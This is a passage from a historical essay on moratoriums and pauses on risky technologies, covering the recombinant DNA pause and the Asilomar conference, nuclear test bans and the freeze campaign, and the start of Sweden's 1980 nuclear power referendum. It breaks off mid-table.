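In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them. That June she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack objected because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, and was a leading figure in the controversy he describes.

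Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. Mertz gave up recombinant DNA work altogether. At a 1972 meeting, somebody asked whether she had put her new hybrid molecules into bacteria. She had sterilized them in an autoclave instead, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

The evidence about SV40 was mildly reassuring. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with the virus, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. Berg and about 100 other scientists reviewed such evidence in January 1973 at the first, much less famous Asilomar meeting. Blood tests later showed that everyone in Berg's laboratory had already been exposed to the virus, though nobody had fallen ill.

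Then the technique became easy. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), spliced two plasmids together and grew the result in *E. coli*. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they soon did the same with a frog gene. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, so his restraint alone could no longer prevent it. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying, "I was really shocked."

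In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter on behalf of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

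The signatories had asked for a narrow, temporary halt, to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Scientists observed it universally, despite many protests, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt was easier to observe than it would be in most fields because it lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and nearly all of them depended on public grants. But some scientists, including Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, gave up experiments they had already begun.

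### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Berg settled the final list of invitations. Most of the guests were molecular biologists, and few had much experience with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had probably had too little experience.

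David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the meeting by setting aside two subjects, military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings. He thought the ethics and politics of engineering humans could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controls research, but decided against it. The group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

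Leaving weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar was defensible, because a 1972 treaty already banned biological weapons. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, was then building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Discussing weapons at the conference would probably not have stopped that programme.

In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers giving up any claim as inventors. At Asilomar, Helling asked Cohen about the application, but Cohen would not discuss it. Most participants knew nothing about it. Cohen told the patent lawyer that he would not profit personally and that the money should go to the university rather than to private business.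 He may well have meant it, but the participants were there to discuss the technique's future and should have known that two of the people who had called for the pause were involved in an application to patent it.

### How "whether" became "under what containment"

Formally, the participants had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, how work could resume. Several things pushed them towards the second question. Baltimore warned that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described lawsuits and government inspectors, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Most importantly, Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, promoted a technical solution in which researchers could breed bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. A group of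 virus specialists stayed up that night and had drafted a design by morning.

The organizers wrote their proposed agreement overnight before the last session. Brenner asked for a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone supported it. At noon, four or five people voted against the whole statement, including James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Cohen. These three were the best-known dissenters, and none of them wanted a longer halt. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted without categorical restrictions. Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law, and Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording.

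The central principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Accepting this principle changes the argument, because almost every experiment may then go ahead at some level of protection, and a ban becomes only the strictest level of restriction. The participants kept a ban on a few experiments, including work with highly dangerous germs and with toxin genes.

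Neither condition for ending the pause had really been met. Nobody had measured the hazards, and the weakened bacteria were still being developed. But the participants allowed many of the riskier experiments only with such bacteria, so for those experiments the pause in effect continued until the bacteria were ready.

### The human insulin gene under the 1976 rules

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. Fredrickson issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains their two containment scales, one for the building and one for the organism.

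Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in microbiology. P2 and P3 added special cabinets and procedures, and P3 also required lower air pressure in the laboratory than in the rest of the building. P4 was an isolated facility with airlocks and showers, of the kind built for the deadliest germs.

Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used standard vectors in *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human bowel. An EK2 system had to be weakened enough that a marker gene on the vector would survive outside the laboratory less than once in 100 million times. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other relevant environments.

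Suppose a researcher in 1977 wanted to find the gene for insulin by putting fragments of human DNA into bacteria. Human DNA counted as primate DNA, which scientists considered the most likely to carry hidden viruses dangerous to people. The guidelines required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 system existed, so the researcher needed a P4 laboratory, and the world had very few. The Asilomar statement would have allowed the same experiment in a "moderate risk" laboratory, roughly P3, with weakened bacteria. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* confirms that the official rules were stricter than the scientists' recommendations.

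The rules changed how researchers tried to produce human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard went to a P4 laboratory in Britain to clone the human insulin gene, but contamination left the team with the rat gene instead. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in April 1976, avoided the strict rules for natural human DNA by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. Those rules did not apply to an artificial gene because it could not contain an unknown virus. Arthur Riggs of the City of Hope Hospital in California, who worked on the artificial gene under contract to Genentech, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech announced bacterial human insulin in September 1978.

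Others broke the rules. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February, kept working with the clones for some weeks, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". This is the simplest kind of decoupling, although the destruction of the clones shows that the rule still had some force.

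### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

The fight the scientists had hoped to avoid began in the summer of 1976 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded public hearings, and the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. A review board of residents, most of them not scientists, heard evidence from both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. The council wrote this into law in February and banned P4 work.

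In Cambridge, ordinary residents also replaced a halt with rules for continuing the research, although they had no grants to lose and had the power to say no. Their decision counts against the view that containment was simply the scientists' way of escaping a ban. The residents did get something Asilomar had not offered, an ordinance that bound everyone in the city, whereas NIH could bind only the institutions it funded.

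Congress tried and failed to close that gap. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for members of Congress, describes bills from 1977 that ranged from a total moratorium, pending a risk assessment, to licences for researchers and laboratories. A major bill got through committee in each house, but none reached the floor. Congress also took no action on a 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work. Cohen and other scientists had campaigned against legislation. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and some, such as Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee.

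Meanwhile, a biotechnology industry was growing. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. The Bayh–Dole Act of the same year encouraged universities to patent inventions from publicly funded research. In October 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made in bacteria, the first medicine produced with recombinant DNA. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had at first halted some recombinant DNA experiments, became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

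### How the guidelines loosened

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH lowers many containment levels and adds a procedure for later revisions |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many *E. coli* K-12 experiments; many researchers need notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further hosts and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts becomes exempt, with exceptions |
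| April 1982 | Rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding; some experiments still need prior review |

NIH's exemption of July 1981 mattered most. Johnson reports that about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, and the exemption freed most of these from the rules. The exempt share was somewhat below 80 per cent because the rules still covered a few kinds of K-12 work, such as cloning genes for potent toxins.

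In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, who had also been at Asilomar, proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The committee passed the proposal to a working group, which disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory.

### Evidence or pressure?

Scientists had some evidence about the risks before the first relaxation. In 1975 Anderson and his colleague William Smith published experiments in which people had swallowed K-12. The results suggested that the strain was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and dismissed the idea that K-12 could accidentally become an epidemic germ. The same year biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria cannot edit introns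 out, so a random piece of human DNA was much less likely to make a working protein in *E. coli* than people had feared.

The best test came slightly later, when Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. This was close to the experiment that had worried Pollack, and it used an animal in which an infection would show. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA infected mice when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The results appeared in 1979, too late to explain the original proposals to relax the rules but in time for the larger changes of 1980 and 1981.

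The historian Susan Wright has made the fullest case that pressure helped relax the guidelines. In her account, scientists who wanted to get back to work, and governments and companies that feared losing a race, turned incomplete evidence into a consensus that the danger had gone. She pointed out that the Falmouth meeting focused on epidemics and covered harm to laboratory workers much less. Yi also thinks that political support for deregulation and private ownership contributed to the relaxation. The dates are consistent with these accounts. NIH published its first proposed revision in September 1977, when the evidence was mostly expert reasoning about K-12, and by 1981 commercial interests were large.

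The evidence probably determined the direction of the change, while pressure affected how fast and how far it went. If commercial interests had been in charge, the committee would hardly have rejected a voluntary code by such a wide margin in 1982, when the industry was stronger than ever. Academic scientists also had their own reasons to dislike the rules, largely unrelated to money. Laboratories have since done these experiments in enormous numbers under light containment, without a known epidemic. That record, which nobody had in 1978, is much stronger evidence than a few years without incident under strict containment.

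### How much the rules delayed

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that Asilomar and the committee probably set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". Walters admired the process and gave no calculation, so this is an insider's informed guess. It is plausible as an upper limit for the field as a whole. The moratorium lasted seven months, and the strictest rules lasted about two and a half years, during which much of the work continued.

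The delay mostly affected research on tumour viruses and mammalian genes, while many experiments with bacterial DNA could resume almost at once. There is no country without rules to compare with, because the industrial countries tightened and relaxed theirs roughly in parallel. The guidelines also restricted some of the experiments that would have measured the danger and helped show whether the guidelines were necessary. Fredrickson observed that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

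Some of the benefit did not depend on the feared hazard being real. Before the controversy, researchers routinely sucked up virus cultures through glass tubes with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. Berg later counted the encouragement of physical safety precautions among the most important consequences of the Asilomar meeting (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*).

### The argument over self-regulation

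Looking back in 2008, Berg thought the scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. He also warned that publicly funded scientists must act before companies dominate a field, or it would be too late. Fredrickson wanted people to judge Asilomar by what its participants could have known at the time, not by the later benefits or the absence of disasters. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter et al., 2016) goes further and credits the NIH guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation.

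The critics mostly accept that the laboratories were safe, but they object to who made the decisions and what counted as a risk. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board and then wrote a history of the controversy, criticized the choice of participants, the unclear decision process and the limits on discussion and dissent. He would have asked public health, environmental and workplace safety organizations for help, though he conceded that the organizers might then have lost control of the issues. Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, scholars of science and society, argue that later scientists learned a bad lesson from Asilomar, which is that experts define the dangers in technical terms and the public learns afterwards which questions remain open.

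The critics are right about the agenda. The participants produced detailed rules for containing bacteria but said almost nothing about patents or the design of human beings, and those questions remained after the fear of an epidemic faded. But a wider meeting would not necessarily have produced better safety rules. Cambridge's residents, who did hear from the critics, reached much the same conclusion about containment. The term "self-regulation" also overstates scientists' control after 1975. They regulated themselves during the seven months of the moratorium, but from then on a government agency controlled their grants, and they faced the threat of legislation until at least 1978.

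In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting and discuss the future of biotechnology. The organizers invited social scientists and others whom the first meeting had largely left out, and put biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms designed for release outside the laboratory on the programme. One of the main subjects was "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria that would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules and might escape recognition by immune systems. Many participants thought that nobody should create them. Groups of participants wrote appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than voting on common rules as the 1975 meeting had. In a paper published that month, Yi argued that the original moratorium had a laudable intention but failed to deal with the commercial motives already at work.

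### The five questions

The signatories of the 1974 letter asked for a temporary halt to certain experiments and got it. Science for the People and others wanted the halt to last until the public had decided. This wider demand is better described as absorbed, because the halt was not extended but the groups eventually gained more of a voice. In December 1978, the government added 14 members to the NIH committee, six of whom were not biologists.

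Growth slowed briefly, with some lines of research delayed a few months and others a few years, but the field as a whole kept expanding and had a product on the market within eight years of the moratorium.

The framework clearly stopped scientists from doing things they wanted to do. Berg's experiment came before it, but the rules led researchers at UCSF to destroy clones, Gilbert to travel to Britain and Genentech to change its plan.

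NIH enforced the guidelines by withholding money. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, Fredrickson restricted his grants. NIH had no such power over private companies. It also funded the research it policed, which Walters admitted was not ideal in theory. To change a rule, NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, after which the director decided.

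The rules tightened between Asilomar and June 1976, then loosened from the end of 1978. They tightened more because of caution and public concern than because of any new sign of danger.

NIH relaxed the rules mainly because of new evidence about the risk, though scientific impatience and commercial competition sped up the change. The evidence was considerably better in 1981 than in 1977, when NIH first proposed relaxing them.

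## Nuclear weapons: the test ban and the freeze

The biologists of 1974 needed only a small number of laboratories to agree to a pause. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had to persuade two rival governments, each of which believed its safety depended on the weapons. In the 1950s they asked for an end to nuclear testing, and in the 1980s for a freeze on all new nuclear weapons.

### A pause in testing that did not last

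Campaigners wanted to end nuclear tests for two reasons. Designers need tests to be confident that a new kind of warhead works, so a complete ban would slow the arms race. Tests in the open air also spread fallout, radioactive dust that drifts with the wind and gets into food. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb in the Pacific, in a test called Bravo, that was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

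The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, the United States and Britain agreed to join that autumn, and the resulting moratorium lasted nearly three years. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists no tests anywhere in 1959 and three in 1960, all of them French.

But the superpowers carried out 111 tests in 1958, some of them rushed through before the talks began. They carried out another 244 in 1961 and 1962, after Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. From 1958 to 1962 they averaged 71 tests a year, compared with 48 in 1957. The pause seems to have shifted tests to other years rather than prevented them.

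### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Negotiators could agree on a ban only where each side could detect cheating. A test in the atmosphere releases debris that other countries can detect from far away. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

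Soon afterwards, new American data wrongly suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought. Air force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and secrecy kept anyone from finding the error for several years. Meanwhile the two sides haggled over inspections. The Americans first asked for 20 a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and President Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

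Some American officials wanted underground tests to continue anyway. John McCone chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which made American warheads. In January 1959 he proposed banning atmospheric tests and continuing underground ones until the two sides agreed on verification. The secretary of state called this politically impossible. Yet the United States offered limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the idea because it avoided the problem of inspections. Negotiators in Moscow then reached agreement in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

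The exemption therefore suited both a Soviet leader who did not want inspectors and American laboratories that wanted to keep testing. The dispute over inspections was probably the decisive obstacle to a complete ban, since Kennedy had pursued one until it was clear that he could not get it. The first article of the *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963) still referred to a future treaty permanently banning all tests, including those underground.

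Kennedy also needed the Senate's approval, which he was unlikely to get if his senior officers testified against the treaty. They supported it on condition that the country adopted four safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* described the first as a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests. The others were modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better detection of Soviet tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

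### Less fallout, more tests

Fedchenko's figures, without the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, give these totals:

| | Atmosphere or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to end of 1963 | 215 | 132 |
| United States, 1964–1992 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union, to end of 1963 | 219 | 2 |
| Soviet Union, 1964–1990 | 0 | 494 |

The two countries obeyed the ban on atmospheric tests but carried out about two-thirds of all their tests after signing it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

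Exposure to fallout still fell sharply. According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and is now about 0.005. Even the peak was less than a twentieth of the natural dose of 2.4 millisieverts, but people living near the test sites received far more than the average. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a technical annex by the UN's radiation committee, estimates that a fifth of the 180,000 people around the Nevada site received more than 3 millisieverts from external radiation alone.

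Practice departed somewhat from policy. The treaty also banned underground tests that sent radioactive debris across a border, but some American and Soviet tests did so. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) shows that the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticize each other publicly.

Weapons development continued with few restrictions. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty aided it by making underground tests routine. Designers used these tests to develop the compact warheads that let one missile attack several targets. In 1971 the United States exploded a device of just under five megatons beneath an Alaskan island to test a warhead for an anti-missile system. The Joint Chiefs did give up some things, including some knowledge of the effects of explosions in the open air and the chance to catch up with the Soviet Union in the very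 largest bombs, which they had not considered important. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

The treaty was a success for people who mainly feared fallout, and a compromise for those who wanted to end all tests, because it ended only some of them. Only the hope of slowing the arms race was absorbed. The treaty may also have helped with Kennedy's further aim of keeping more countries from getting the bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

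### The freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in late 1979 and published it with three peace groups in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union for a mutual freeze on the "testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The physicists Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel (1983), who quoted the *Call*, saw it as a response to the race to build weapons that could destroy the other side's. A country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, perhaps on a false alarm. A freeze would have left every existing warhead in place, at least at first, but blocked the more accurate ones that made this danger worse.

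The freeze movement grew quickly. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate voted on freeze proposals, in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The proposals passed in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent favoured a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

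In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 to 202 and endorsed President Reagan's arms talks instead. After Democratic gains in the November elections, it passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149. By then its supporters had accepted several qualifications. The resolution made a freeze an objective for American negotiators but did not require the government to stop anything in the meantime. The most important amendment, from Elliott Levitas of Georgia, passed by 221 to 203 and provided that a freeze would lapse if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a specified time. The Republican-led Senate rejected the freeze that October.

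Twenty days after passing the resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for developing and flight-testing the MX. The MX was a land-based missile with ten warheads, accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which made it the kind of weapon the freeze was meant to prevent. The resolution had received 278 votes and the House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members voted for both measures.

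Those members could have cast both votes sincerely. The resolution called for a mutual freeze, and a member could believe that the Soviet Union would agree to one only if the United States was going ahead with the MX. Several moderates, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, had also offered to support the missile if Reagan took a more flexible position in the arms talks. But the two votes show that the resolution committed members to little, and Congress funded the first production missiles later that year.

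### Reductions and build-down as alternatives

Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and that reductions would be better. In May 1982, two months after Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution, Reagan proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START. Each side would cut its ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, with no more than 2,500 of them on land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had more than 5,000 warheads on land-based missiles and would have had to scrap over half. The United States had about 2,150 and could have added some, including warheads on the MX missile. The Soviet government refused the proposal.

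Senator William Cohen of Maine proposed the "build-down", with support from Sam Nunn and Charles Percy. In its original form, a country would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Reagan added a version to his START proposals in October 1983, with different ratios for different weapons and a minimum yearly cut of about 5 per cent.

Suppose a country has 1,000 old warheads, each with a 30 per cent chance of destroying a missile silo, and replaces them with new ones that have an 80 per cent chance. If it aims each warhead at a different silo, the two-for-one rule has these results:

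| New warheads added | Old warheads left | Total warheads | Silos destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 600 | 800 | 340 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 400 |

The arsenal halves, but its ability to destroy silos rises by a third. With half as many warheads, that ability rises whenever each new warhead is more than twice as effective as an old one. Accuracy matters much less against cities, so 500 warheads would threaten roughly half as much as 1,000, and the reduction would still have some value. Supporters also hoped that countries would replace missiles carrying many warheads with single-warhead missiles, which are less tempting targets.

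A freeze would therefore have stopped modernisation without reducing the number of weapons, while build-down would have reduced the number and let modernisation continue. Reagan could fairly say that he was offering deeper cuts than the campaigners had first asked for, but his two proposals responded to their demand for a halt to new weapons without granting it. Neither proposal led to an agreement at the time, because the Soviet Union left the talks at the end of 1983, after American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe.

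Some supporters of the freeze would not have been disappointed by arms talks. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Forsberg recalled that the movement began as a way to support people in Washington who wanted good arms control agreements.

### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, many of them only a few years old. Each side also let in the other's inspectors, which Khrushchev had refused to do on any useful scale. The first START treaty followed in 1991.

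The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has a little over 12,000 in 2026. Most of the decline came in the two decades after the 1986 peak. In recent years it has come from dismantling warheads already out of service, while the number available for use has begun to rise slowly.

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. Like the earlier treaty, it came with safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* lists the American conditions, beginning with a research programme to keep existing warheads reliable without exploding them. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999.

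The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not taken effect because it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Even so, the tally, last reviewed in October 2025, lists only North Korea as having tested since 1998, most recently in 2017. This near-halt in testing is closer to what the campaigners of the 1950s wanted than anything they got at the time.

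The restraint now looks less secure. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. The same month New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired without a successor. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

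### How much did the movement cause?

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks the movement had a large effect. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, soon after the freeze proposal reached Congress, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His national security adviser Robert McFarlane later told Wittner that the administration saw the movement as a threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. Gorbachev, who often met the movement's leaders, said that his new approach "took into account and absorbed the conclusions and demands" of antiwar groups, among others.

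Other scholars give more credit to Reagan. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates his change of policy to January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took power, and attributes it mainly to his fear of nuclear war after several scares the previous autumn. The historian Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign began. Many conservatives instead credit the military build-up. George Bush, in remarks recalled on ZNetwork, said that the Russians could not keep up and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War.

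The movement probably did affect when Reagan offered talks and how he spoke about nuclear war, since the dates fit and his own officials admitted to feeling the pressure. European protest also had an effect, and an earlier one. Reagan recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that opinion in West Germany and elsewhere was partly why his first secretary of state wanted early negotiations. The evidence that the movement caused the cuts is weaker. Warhead numbers kept rising until 1986, when the campaign had already faded, and fell fastest as the Soviet Union weakened and collapsed. Gorbachev's tribute is some evidence for the movement's influence, but he had good reason to flatter Western peace groups.

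Wittner also exaggerates when he writes that the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. The United States put its Trident II submarine missile into service in 1990, and Russia deployed a new land-based missile in 1997. The United States did stop producing new warheads, but largely because the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped making their plutonium cores after the FBI raided it in 1989 over environmental crimes.

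### The five questions

The 1963 treaty did not slow testing, and the response to the freeze did not slow the growth in warheads for several years. Testing and the number of warheads later fell a long way, and testing almost stopped.

The test ban treaty stopped tests that the American military wanted to conduct. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had called for energetic testing "in all environments", and four months later they accepted a ban in three of them. The freeze resolution stopped nothing directly, but in 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan had requested, partly because of doubts about arms control and partly because nobody had found a safe place to put them. The 1987 treaty went furthest, since both governments destroyed weapons they had recently paid for.

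Only the governments could enforce these agreements, and they could also leave them. A government can leave the 1963 treaty with just three months' notice. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Limits on testing tightened for more than thirty years. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and the moratoriums of the early 1990s and the 1996 treaty followed. Limits on missiles and warheads tightened from 1987 until about 2010 but have since largely disappeared.

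Evidence about fallout was a main reason for the 1963 treaty, and mistaken evidence about earthquakes made a complete ban harder to reach. Since then, limits have tightened and loosened mostly with relations between the rival powers. The agreements of 2010 and earlier lapsed even though no one had found that nuclear weapons were less dangerous.

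## Nuclear power: Sweden's 1980 referendum

Sweden's March 1980 referendum on nuclear power gave voters three options, called "lines", rather than the for-or-against choice American voters had on a nuclear freeze in 1982. All three lines promised to end nuclear power, but two of them first allowed the country to go from six working reactors to twelve.

### From an accident to a referendum

In the early 1970s every party in the Swedish parliament supported a plan for eleven reactors. *Summary of the Swedish nuclear power referendum* (Abrahamson and Johansson, 1980) reports that the power companies planned for 25 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990, about three times what those reactors would provide.

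The Centre Party, which had begun as a farmers' party, came out against nuclear power in 1973. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister after the 1976 election, but he had to govern with two parties that supported nuclear power. According to *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013), his coalition partners pushed him into starting up a reactor, which he had personally promised not to do. The coalition broke up over nuclear power in 1978.

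Opponents had already asked for a referendum several times. In a 1978–79 motion, the Left Party Communists complained that the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, had rejected the idea every time they proposed it.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and the American nuclear industry responded with its own safety programme. Opposition to nuclear power in Sweden rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, had long supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum. On 4 April he announced that he now favoured one, and the other parties agreed within hours. In *Saving Swedish Energy Policy*, Lofstedt (1992) explains that Palme feared losing anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party in the September election.

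Lofstedt also thinks that the promise of a later vote made nuclear power a non-issue in that election. This seems too strong, because more voters in Holmberg and Hedberg's surveys named nuclear power as their most important issue than named any other. A new law prevented any more reactors from starting before the referendum.

### Three ways to end nuclear power

The official results, Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), include the full text of the ballot papers:

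| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
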